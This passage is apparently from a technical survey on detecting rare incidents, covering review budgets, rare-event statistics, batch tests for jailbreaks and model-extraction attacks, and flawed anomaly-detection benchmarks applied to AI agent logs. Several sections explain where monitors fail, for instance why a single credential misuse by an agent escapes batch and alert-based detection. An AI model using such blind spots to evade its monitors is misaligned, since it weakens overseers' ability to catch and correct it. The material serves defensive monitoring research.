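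### Ranking under a review budget

When most alarms are false, acting on all of them wastes effort, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for computer networks. If a company can review only 100 sessions and picks them at random from the 1,004 alarms, it will find 0.4 incidents on average. If it reviews the 100 sessions with the highest scores instead, it could find all 4 detected incidents or none, depending on where they rank.

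With a fixed review budget, a detector should therefore rank sessions rather than classify them as harmful or harmless. The useful measure is recall within the budget, which is the share of all incidents that appear in the top 100 sessions. Reviewers don't read the other 904 alarms, so those alarms add no work. Discord searches suit this approach because they already return a ranked list.

To reach the top 100 of a million sessions, an incident must score higher than about 99.99% of ordinary ones. Common measures of accuracy hardly reflect this requirement. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary session. A detector with an excellent AUROC of 0.99 still ranks about 10,000 ordinary sessions above each incident on average.

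A second stage of review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a more expensive model reviews all 1,004 flagged sessions, again catches 80% of the incidents, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It would pass on about 3 incidents and 10 false alarms, a precision of 24%, and a person could read them all in an afternoon. This calculation assumes that the two stages' mistakes are unrelated. If the model tends to flag the same harmless sessions as the detector, more false alarms will remain.

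### What a random sample can rule out

A random 1% sample of the million sessions has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of containing at least one of the 5 incidents. For a 95% chance, the company would have to review about 45% of all sessions.

A sample without incidents still puts a limit on how common they can be. If a proportion *p* of sessions are incidents, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and recommended it for samples of more than 30. An operator who reviews 10,000 sessions and finds no incidents can be 95% confident that the rate is at most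 3 in 10,000. But that allows up to 300 incidents in a million sessions, 60 times the number in the example. To lower the limit to 5 in a million, the operator would have to review 600,000 sessions without finding an incident.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The sample must also be random. Finding no incidents in the 100 highest-scoring sessions gives no such limit for the rest of the traffic, which is a reason to reserve part of the review budget for randomly chosen sessions.

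People can easily misuse the limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known about the risk. If each incident cost $1 million, an operator who multiplied that cost by the limit would budget $300 million per million sessions, when the true figure in the example is $5 million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose reviewers look for ten kinds of incident in the same 10,000 sessions and find none. Adding the ten separate limits gives 30 in 10,000, although the same evidence supports a limit of 3 in 10,000 for all ten kinds together.

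### Failures of kinds not yet seen

Reviewers usually find some failures, and these contain information about the ones they have yet to encounter. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

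probability of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions, find 200 failures and sort them by kind. Some kinds occur dozens of times, and 12 occur only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimate that about 6% of future failures will be of kinds the reviewers have not seen. Since failures occur in 2% of sessions, a new kind should appear in about 0.12% of sessions, or 1,200 in a million.

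To see why, the reviewers can set aside one failure at a time and check whether the other 199 include another of its kind. Only the 12 failures whose kinds occurred once will have no match. Each of those would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest, so the frequency of such surprises in the sample is a good guide to their future frequency.

The estimate is imprecise in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n* for *n* observations. This corresponds to an error of about 5.5 percentage points with 200 failures, nearly as large as the estimate of 6%, and about 0.8 points with 10,000. Even large samples do not guarantee a small error relative to the true value. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the estimator is not consistent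 for every distribution, so analysts have to make assumptions about how common the various kinds of failure are.

The standard version assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. Deployment logs meet neither condition. A faulty update can cause the same failure in hundreds of sessions within an hour, and a new tool creates failures that were previously impossible. Users change as well. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM* (2026) examines how the prompts people send to a model after its release differ from those used to train it to follow instructions.

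The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide failures into kinds. It is 100% if they treat every failure as unique and 0% if they put all failures in a single "error" category. It covers only failures that they can recognise. If an operator applies the formula to a detector's alarms instead of a random sample, it estimates how often the detector will flag something new, but doesn't cover the kinds of failure the detector never flags.

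### How ordinary traffic dilutes a signal

Some harmful activity is too subtle to recognise in a single session but affects the average across many. An attacker who tries thousands of variations of a prompt may shift the mix of requests even if each one looks innocent, although ordinary traffic weakens this signal.

Suppose each session has some numerical score, and harmful sessions score higher by Δ on average. If a share ε of traffic is harmful, the overall average rises by only εΔ. Random variation in the average of *n* sessions has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For the rise to equal *z* standard errors, the operator needs:

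*n* = (*z*σ / εΔ)²

The number of sessions needed therefore grows as 1/ε². If harmful traffic becomes ten times rarer, the operator needs a hundred times as much data. The table assumes that harmful sessions score two standard deviations higher and that the operator wants a shift of three standard errors.

| Share of harmful sessions | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 225 |
| 1% | 22,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,250,000 |
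| 5 in a million | 90 billion |

At a million sessions a week, the last row would take more than 1,700 years. An average can reveal incidents that rare only if their scores differ enormously from those of other sessions, and ranking individual sessions would then find them much sooner.

Liu, Guo and Dong measured the effect on requests to language models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026). They studied attacks in which someone sends a model many queries to train a copy of it on the answers. The detector converts each query into an embedding, then uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare a batch of incoming queries with batches of known harmless ones. The statistic is high when queries within each batch resemble one another more than they resemble queries in the other batch. Comparisons between pairs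 of harmless batches set the alarm threshold, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught every batch in which an attacker sent at least 25% of the queries, 93.7% of batches in which the attacker sent 10%, and 59.0% of batches in which the attacker sent 5%. In a separate test on five of the fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%. However, 5% is 10,000 times the share of incidents in the running example.

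The reference data must also be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of it with attack queries, detection of batches containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, detection fell to 0.3%, because the reference now had the same composition as the batches under attack. Harmless batches looked abnormal by comparison, and 62.7% of them raised alarms. An operator who builds the reference from old logs without knowing what incidents they contain could have the same problem.

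If harmful sessions resemble one another, a test that compares whole distributions can detect them with less data than a test that compares averages. Suppose they all fall in a small region of the representation that contains only 0.1% of ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of sessions are harmful, that region would contain about 9 ordinary and 9 harmful sessions out of 9,000, an excess of three standard deviations. A test of the average would need 2.25 million sessions to reach the same threshold. But nobody knows in advance which region to check, and a search of many regions will find some that are crowded by chance.

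*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) presents a search of this kind called SPARKER. It places a few bell-shaped detectors in the data and trains them to move towards regions where the data under inspection differ from a clean reference. The detectors start wide so they can explore, then gradually narrow. They also repel one another so that they don't all settle on the same anomaly. To allow for chance patterns, the program repeats the search on 300 clean samples and checks how often it finds something equally striking.

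The researchers mixed lines written by a language model in the style of Dante into samples of 1,000 lines of text. When the model had written 5% of the lines, SPARKER detected nearly all the samples, at least five times as many as any method they compared it with. In a test on images, it detected 46% of samples containing 1% anomalies, while other methods designed for unfamiliar data stayed below 20%. All these results use a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of clean samples. An operator who tested one batch an hour at that threshold would receive about one false alarm a day, and would still have to find the harmful sessions in any batch that raised a true alarm.

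*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the same general approach to prompts. Most defences check prompts and answers one at a time, and attackers can evade them by repeatedly revising a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). The proposed test compares the hidden states of a batch of prompts (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes them) with those of a reference set free of attacks. On a dataset of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also showed which features of the hidden states distinguished the attacks. The jailbreaks formed two nearly unrelated groups, one of direct requests and one of requests placed inside an elaborate set-up.

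The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so the features reflect how people write as well as what they intend. The test is promising for sustained attacks, in which one person sends many similar prompts. An agent that misuses a credential once adds only a single session to the batch, and the test will usually miss it because the other sessions dilute its effect.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

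The methods so far either need data in which the harmful behaviour has occurred or can only put a limit on its rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that has produced a safe answer still has some probability of producing a harmful one, which the researchers call its elicitation probability, *p*. They estimated *p* by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts then yields 1,000 probabilities even if the model never misbehaves.

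A few prompts at the top of the range usually account for much of the risk. To predict how high that range extends in a larger set, the method works as follows:

1. It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
2. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that many distributions follow such a line in their upper tail.
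3. It extends the line to the point where *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*. This is the score that about one prompt in *n* will exceed, and therefore a forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. −log *p* then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues, it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

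Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data.

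They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, which equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, it is 63%. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The line depends on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The deployments they studied were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

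They suggest that developers could use the method to monitor live traffic, tracking the highest elicitation probability as a warning of behaviour that has not yet occurred. This would be considerably harder for agents than for chatbots, because to estimate how often an agent would delete a database in a given situation, an operator would have to recreate the situation and run the agent many times. The operator must also define the behaviour beforehand, so the method can forecast only dangers that are already known.

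### Estimating harm separately

None of these quantities measures harm. Precision gives equal weight to a trivial leak and a catastrophic one, and Axelsson noted that his analysis did not distinguish between kinds of intrusion. In the Good–Turing example, the 6% of failures of unseen kinds might be formatting errors or destroyed databases. Batch tests measure the difference between traffic and the reference, which can arise because the company has launched in a new country.

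*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) presents a test meant to reduce false alarms by checking whether new data are substantially worse than the reference, not merely different. However, the test measures "worse" by outlier scores, so unless those scores reflect consequences, it will flag harmless novelties and miss thefts that look routine.

To set priorities, an operator therefore needs to combine the probability of an incident with a separate estimate of its consequences. Suppose one session has a 20% chance of being an incident that costs $100, and another has a 0.1% chance of being one that costs $1 million. The expected losses are $20 and $1,000, so reviewers should read the second session first, even though it is 200 times less likely to be an incident. The same reasoning can justify a detector with very low precision. If each review costs $10, checking the 1,004 alarms in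 the running example costs about $10,000, or $2,500 for each incident found. That is worth paying if early discovery prevents a loss of $1 million, but not if the incidents are minor.

Estimating an action's consequences requires details about what it affected, such as the amount of a payment, the sensitivity of a file or whether anyone can reverse the change. These details are mostly in the tool arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry's format omits by default.

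## Tests on labelled time series and software logs

Researchers measure how often a detector is right by running it on data in which people have marked the anomalies. Most of these tests use time series from machines, sensors and medical devices, or logs from conventional software. Both kinds of data are far more regular than the activity of AI agents. For years, many published results relied on a few flawed datasets and on a scoring rule under which random guesses could score higher than the best detectors.

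### Flaws in the standard time-series benchmarks

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the test data that most papers then used. The data came from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and a research group whose collection is called OMNI. They concluded that most of the individual series were too easy, had wrong labels, contained far too many anomalies, or had anomalies where someone could find them with a naive guess.

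Wu and Keogh called a problem trivial if a single line of basic MATLAB code could solve it. A typical line flags any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. Such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%), and 193 of those needed only one adjustable number. The comparison favoured the one-liners, because Wu and Keogh searched for settings that worked on each series, which required knowing the answers. Still, a series that can be solved with a single threshold cannot show that a complicated detector is better than a simple one. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly was a change of many orders of magnitude. An agent whose activity jumped that much would set off an ordinary rate limit, so success on such data is no evidence that a detector would catch the incidents that rate limits miss.

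The labels were often doubtful too. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, among them Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero, although each of its alarms had a real cause. Labelled AI logs could easily have the same problem, because if the labels cover only the incidents that people noticed, any other incident a detector finds will count as a false alarm.

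Anomalies were also far too common. In some NASA series, one continuous anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and one OMNI series has 21 separate anomalies in a short stretch. Wu and Keogh expect the share of anomalous data to be only slightly above zero in most real settings. Precision depends heavily on this share, so a detector with high precision on these series may raise almost nothing but false alarms in deployment.

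Several anomalies in one series also make it hard to compare detectors. Wu and Keogh imagine a failing pump that spoils a batch of product on each of ten nights. One detector finds only the first failure and another finds only the last. Both found one anomaly out of ten, but the first could have saved ten batches and the second only one.

Many of the Yahoo and NASA anomalies come near the end of their series, probably because many machines run until they fail. A program that always flags the last reading therefore has a good chance of being right. Traces of failed agent runs might have the same bias, since a run often stops soon after something goes wrong.

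### One anomaly per series

Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon all four collections and published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each test series contains exactly one anomaly. The detector names the most likely location, and its score is the share of series it gets right. Lyu (2026) reports in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that the archive has 250 series with a median length of about 30,000 readings. The median anomaly lasts 101 readings, and the median share of anomalous readings in a series is 0.34%.

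Some of the anomalies are natural, and Wu and Keogh confirmed them with separate evidence. For example, they confirmed an anomaly in a recording of a patient's pulse with an electrocardiogram from the same session, which showed a single abnormal heartbeat. They created other anomalies themselves. One series records the force of a limping person's right foot on a plate, and they replaced one step with a step of the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers found the change after careful inspection. Wu and Keogh also asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so good labelled anomalies are scarce even in a mature field.

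The archive is much better than the collections it replaced, but its design, with one anomaly per series, suits discord methods unusually well. A discord search always returns the most isolated window, which is what the task requires, and having a single anomaly rules out the twin-freak problem, in which two similar anomalies hide each other. Keogh has spent much of his career developing discord methods and would understandably favour such a design, but other researchers should take its advantage to those methods into account when they read the results.

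Operators of AI systems face a harder task because they don't know whether a given log contains an incident. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that their format does not test specificity, the ability to raise no alarm when nothing is wrong, and say that researchers should test it separately. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) mentions as another drawback that every problem in the archive is a single series. The archive therefore cannot test searches for unusual combinations of events across several series.

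### How point adjustment rewarded guessing

Many detectors owed their high scores to point adjustment, a rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags at least one reading in a labelled anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. Researchers then calculate precision, recall and their combination, F1, from the adjusted results.

Suppose a series has 10,000 readings, including one anomaly that lasts 100 readings, and a detector flags 2% of all readings at random. The probability that it misses all 100 anomalous readings is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so it flags at least one of them 87% of the time. On average it flags 2 anomalous and 198 normal readings, which gives a precision of 1%, a recall of 2% and an F1 of about 1.3%. If it flags at least one anomalous reading, adjustment credits it with all 100. Its recall then rises to 100%, its precision to 34% and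 its F1 to 50%.

Longer anomalies make this worse. If the anomaly covers 1,000 of the 10,000 readings, the same random detector is almost certain to hit it and has an adjusted F1 of about 92%. The scoring rule is therefore far more misleading on datasets with the high anomaly density that Wu and Keogh criticised. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which random scores had a higher adjusted F1 than the leading detectors on most benchmark datasets. Without adjustment, the random scores had the lowest F1. *Position* (2024), a critical paper on the state of the field, calls the adjusted score flawed but reports it because it is still commonly used.

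Point adjustment is reasonable in one respect, because a single alarm during an incident may be enough to make a person look. But it wrongly counts the incident as 100 successes while counting each false alarm only once. In the example, a reviewer would have to check 99 harmless readings for each anomalous one.

Lu and colleagues describe a related error that occurs without any adjustment. Suppose a boiler leaks all day on Christmas and a detector flags the whole day plus the first minute of the next. If researchers treat each minute as a separate test, the F1 is 0.9997. Four digits are too precise for a score based on one detected leak.

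### What the newer metrics reward

Several metrics have replaced point adjustment. PA%K applies the adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of an anomaly's readings, so with K at 20, the random detector in the example would almost never benefit from it. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. Volume under the surface (VUS) combines results over many alarm thresholds and allows for small errors in timing. Its two versions are VUS-ROC, which compares recall with the false-positive rate, and VUS-PR, which compares recall with precision.

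Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on these metrics. For each series, these detectors produced random numbers, wandering curves or arbitrarily placed spikes. Lyu counted a metric as inflated on a series if one of them reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors, including the matrix profile. With a single attempt, random scores inflated each of the new metrics on at most 11% of the UCR series. But researchers often run a detector several times and report the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, inflation rose to 98% of series for affiliation F1 and 60% for VUS-ROC, but only 8% for VUS-PR.

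Precision explains most of the difference. A random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous readings, however often it runs, and in the UCR archive this share is tiny. Its ROC score averages about one half but varies widely because each series has only one anomaly, so the best of many attempts can be high by luck. Affiliation F1 is lenient even without repeated attempts, since a single random attempt typically scores 0.68. Random attempts still inflated VUS-PR on 25% of Numenta's series. Lyu's results also depend on a small set of reference detectors, all of which Lyu ran on the data instead of using published scores.

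The scores of the real detectors are even more relevant to rare incidents. When Lyu chose the best of the six detectors for each UCR series, the median VUS-ROC was 1.00, but the median VUS-PR was only 0.47. The detectors ranked anomalous readings above nearly all normal ones, but there were so many normal readings that many of the top-ranked readings were still false alarms. This happened even though 0.34% of readings were anomalous, a share 680 times larger than in the previous section's example, where 5 sessions in a million were incidents. Reporting a detector's ROC score for AI logs without its precision could easily make an unusable system look nearly perfect.

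### How discords compare with other detectors

The strongest claims for discords come from people who work on them. According to Lu and colleagues, a comparison of twelve detectors on 13,766 datasets found the matrix profile and a related method, NORMA, significantly better than all the others. The matrix profile did this well even though the data included the repeated anomalies that the benchmark's creators had reportedly added to lower its scores. Lu and colleagues also say that discords are the only detection method that more than a hundred independent teams have used on real problems, such as climate records and measurements of buildings.

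In some tests, the top discord marked an event that people would struggle to see. During a 20-second recording of an electric motor's vibration, with 244,189 readings, somebody briefly applied a load. The change is hard to find by eye even in a close-up of the right region, but the top left-discord was in the correct place. In a heartbeat recording, the top discord was an abnormal beat that a cardiologist said was at the limit of what he could detect. However, these recordings are highly regular apart from one known event, so it is unclear whether discords would do as well if the normal data contained many different activities.

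Some neural networks learn to predict the next readings from earlier ones, while others learn to reconstruct a window from a compressed version of it. In both cases, a large error suggests an anomaly. Wu and Keogh wrote in 2020 that they knew of no paper with forceful, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperformed much simpler methods. In one of their illustrations, a discord search and Telemanom, a well-known neural detector, both found an abnormal beat in a one-minute heart recording. After Wu and Keogh added noise, only the discord search still located the beat. They presented this test on a single recording as a way of comparing methods, not as a general ranking.

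Larger benchmarks have since improved the evidence. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, which has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, twice as many series as the largest previous collection. TSB-AD uses VUS-PR as its main metric and also covers foundation models, which are pretrained on large amounts of varied data. *TAB* (2025) aims to correct problems with datasets and experimental procedures, and compares 44 approaches.

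These efforts have not identified a single best detector. Reviewing earlier work in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) say that surveys of the field, including the TSB-AD paper, all indicate that no detector suits every purpose. Lyu found that even the choice of metric can change which detector ranks first. Among the metrics that held up best in his tests, the top detector differed between metrics on 63% of series, although he warns that this figure is rough because he compared only six detectors.

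Stanzione and colleagues built their own benchmark, SHAD, whose data are more like those from an AI deployment than recordings of heartbeats or footsteps are. It has 215 recordings of a storage system that spreads files over several servers. Each recording lasts about 18 hours and contains 171 quantities, measured once a minute. The researchers ran the same workload every time, and in many runs they cut off disks, disrupted a server's network connection or stopped storage programs. They knew what they had broken and when, so the labels are much more reliable than labels people add afterwards.

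Of the 18 detectors tested, most of the best were neural networks trained on 83 recordings without failures. But KMAD, an unsupervised method based on clustering, performed about as well as these networks, with no statistically significant difference. The networks were better at finding faint problems, such as the loss of one disk, which unsupervised methods tended to treat as noise. KMAD was better at finding failures that disrupted the whole system, perhaps because the networks handled such unfamiliar data badly.

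This matters for AI deployments because an unauthorised action by one agent resembles the lost disk more than the system-wide failure. In SHAD, the detectors that caught faint problems needed a large set of clean recordings of the same workload. An operator of AI agents can seldom guarantee that old logs are free of incidents, and the agents' tasks keep changing. SHAD's workload was almost entirely four types of request in fixed proportions, and about 95% of requests retrieved a file. The networks would therefore probably work better on an agent that performs one narrow task than on a general assistant.

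### From log lines to event templates

Most detectors for software logs work on templates that a parser extracts from the log messages. For example, "Login failed for alice from 10.0.0.5" and "Login failed for bob from 10.0.0.9" both become "Login failed for <\*> from <\*>".

A widely used parser called Drain sorts lines by their length and opening words, then groups those with similar wording. Newer parsers use a language model to infer the template from several lines in a group. All of these parsers need differing examples of an event to identify which words change. If the log contains only the line about alice, nothing in it indicates that "alice" can change and "failed" cannot. Parsers are therefore most likely to make mistakes with the rarest events, which are often the ones investigators care about most.

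Hodaeian, Li and Chen (2026), in *TRAIL*, measured this problem on Loghub-2.0, a collection of 50.4 million lines from 14 systems with known correct templates. They defined a template as rare if fewer than five lines matched it. Of the 3,484 templates, 687 (about 20%) were rare, but they accounted for only 1,446 lines. One rare template occurred twice in the 16.6 million lines logged by a supercomputer called Thunderbird. It reported repeated authentication failures, a possible sign of an attack.

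The table shows how five existing parsers performed. Parsing accuracy is the share of lines with the correct template. Grouping accuracy is the share of lines that the parser placed in the correct group, even if it got the template's wording wrong.

| Parser | Approach | Parsing accuracy, frequent lines | Parsing accuracy, rare lines | Grouping accuracy, rare lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEL | Rules | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
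| Drain | Tree | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| LILAC | Language model | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| LibreLog | Language model | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| EFParser | Language model | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

All five parsers did worse on rare lines. Drain found the correct template for only about one rare line in five. However, most parsers grouped rare lines correctly, so the lines usually reach the detector as separate events with incorrect templates. For example, if the parser keeps the username "alice" as a fixed word in a failed-login template, the next failed login by someone else will look like a new kind of event. This may cause a false alarm, and it also hides the repetition that a search for rare motifs needs.

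Wrong grouping can do more damage. If a parser treats the second word of "Backup created" and "Backup deleted" as a variable, both lines become "Backup <\*>". A detector that receives only templates then cannot tell the deletion from a routine backup. LILAC put 22% of rare lines in the wrong group, but Hodaeian and colleagues did not report how many of those were grouped with a common event.

The paper's own parser, TRAIL, creates the missing variety. It marks values such as addresses, file paths and user names in a rare line, asks a language model for other plausible values of the same type, and produces five artificial lines. It then infers the template from a varied selection of real and artificial lines, and checks that the template matches all the real lines. TRAIL's parsing accuracy on rare lines was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for EFParser, the best of the existing parsers. TRAIL took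 an average of 2,503 seconds per dataset, while Drain took 412.

A parser that got all 1,446 rare lines wrong would lose only 0.003 percentage points of accuracy over the full collection, so standard scores would hardly have revealed such errors. Better parsing also doesn't guarantee better detection, because even a correct template leaves out values such as an email's recipient or a deleted folder's name.

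### Predicting the next event

Once a log is a sequence of templates, a detector can learn which events normally follow which. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues introduced in 2017, made this approach popular. It uses an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. The network trains on logs of normal operation. During monitoring, it uses the most recent events to assign a probability to every possible next event. DeepLog raises an alarm if the event that occurs is not among the few most likely ones.

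Suppose an agent has just downloaded a script and scanned it for malicious code. The network might give a probability of 70% to running the script, 25% to deleting it and 0.1% to sending an email. If DeepLog accepts the two most likely events, sending an email triggers an alarm. Unlike a discord search, DeepLog doesn't need an earlier copy of the whole sequence, so it can accept a new combination of familiar steps if each step is plausible. This should reduce false alarms, but DeepLog can also miss an incident if every step looks reasonable after the previous one.

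Results depend heavily on how many events the detector accepts. If a log has 29 event types and the detector accepts the nine most likely, almost a third of the types will pass at any point. A shorter list catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms when the system does something rare but legitimate. Agents have many legitimate ways to continue a task, so their operators would probably need a fairly long list.

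A second part of DeepLog monitors the values in variable fields, such as the time an operation takes. Extending this to account names and amounts would be useful for agent logs, but researchers have little opportunity to develop the idea with the most common test data. Wittkopp (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*, sorts log anomalies into unusual events, unusual values and events that are unusual only in their context. He found no unusual values in the BGL dataset, a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on BGL without being able to flag an agent's use of the wrong credential.

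### Why high scores on HDFS and BGL prove little

BGL and HDFS, the Hadoop storage log described earlier, are two of the most common test datasets for log detectors. Wittkopp reports near-perfect F1 scores of 0.98 to 1.0 for his own detector on public and industry logs, with and without labelled training data. Such scores are less impressive if the data are easy or repetitive, as they are in HDFS.

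Xiao and colleagues found only 589 distinct combinations of event counts in HDFS, so a table marking each one as normal or anomalous would classify sessions as accurately as any detector that uses only counts. Detectors that use the order of events benefit instead from the many sessions that are exact repeats. If researchers split the sessions randomly into training and test data, the training data will probably contain copies of most test sessions, so a high score may reflect memorisation more than an ability to recognise new problems.

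BGL has more variety, but a simple rule may still work fairly well on it. A program that flagged every window with a new template would have caught more than half of the later anomalies without learning anything about sequences. Its precision would depend on how many normal windows also contained new templates.

Some of these templates may not represent new events. Xiao and colleagues' parser found 2,746 templates in BGL, while the Loghub-2.0 version, which has 4.6 million lines, contains only 320 correct ones. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the parser probably split many single events into several templates. If so, some of what a detector treats as new in BGL is the result of parsing errors.

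Evidence that complex detectors outperform simple ones on such logs is also weak. In an experiment mentioned earlier, replacing meaningful representations of log events with random ones that only identified the event type barely lowered the scores. Wittkopp compared methods on the related task of labelling individual log lines when the approximate times of failures are known. He trained each method repeatedly on its own improved labels. His own neural method and Rocchio, a simple text-classification method from the 1970s, both improved with each round, while DeepLog got worse. This shows that a more complex method can be less robust when its training labels are uncertain, as they would be in most AI deployments. It does not show that Rocchio is the better detector, because DeepLog was designed for a different task.

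### Language models and production logs

Large language models now dominate research on log analysis. *LLM4Log* reviewed 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used them or their smaller predecessors. Few appeared before 2023, and most came out in 2024 and 2025. About two thirds of the work was on anomaly detection and parsing. Research has also expanded into finding the causes of failures and summarising logs for operators.

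Language models can compensate for some weaknesses of earlier detectors. They can match differently worded messages and combine a log with other evidence, such as source code or reports of past incidents. Some systems skip parsing and give the model nearly raw text, which preserves the values that templates remove. But *LLM4Log* also lists serious drawbacks. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, are expensive to run on every line, and may invent explanations that mislead the people responding to an incident. Rare events and changes in log formats remain open problems. The review covers software logs and excludes papers that relied only on other data, such as the traces that follow a request through several services. Its findings therefore come mostly from programs that can write only the messages their developers chose in advance.

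Companies have run into problems that benchmarks do not measure. In *LogPilot*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how engineers at ByteDance investigate failures in the company's cloud services. They found that general anomaly detectors often overwhelmed engineers with irrelevant log entries or missed important evidence. Sometimes the logs did not contain the critical event at all. LogPilot starts from an alert, such as a fall in the share of successful requests, rather than a general search for anomalies. It uses the alert's definition to retrieve the logs of the requests that caused it, groups similar requests, and gives a language model one example from each group.

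In tests on real alerts, engineers rated LogPilot's summaries 50% more useful than those of the best earlier systems, and each diagnosis cost about $0.07. LogPilot is valuable when many requests fail in the same way, but it begins with a frequency-based method. Jiang and colleagues note that engineers usually regard a single refused request on one server as noise. An agent that successfully misuses a credential once would not lower the success rate, so it would not trigger a diagnosis.

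### Why anomaly labels rarely measure severity

Almost all of these datasets label readings, lines or sessions only as normal or anomalous. If a dataset contains nine harmless anomalies and one disaster, a detector that misses only the disaster has 90% recall, while one that finds only the disaster has 10%. Researchers cannot use such data to test whether a detector favours severe incidents, even if every label is correct.

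SHAD is an exception because Stanzione and colleagues recorded how critical each failure was. They tested whether five language models could detect failures in the recordings and identify their type, timing and severity. The models received summary statistics, an image with a chart for each of the 171 quantities, or a written description of that image. Nearly all the models flagged every recording as anomalous, including the normal ones. Their average F1 for severity was 16% at best, and it did not improve noticeably even when the researchers told the models that there was a failure and which components it affected.

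Each model had only one attempt, without tools or training on the system, so a better setup might improve the results. For example, a model that could look up which files a disk held and whether copies existed would have a much better basis for its answer.

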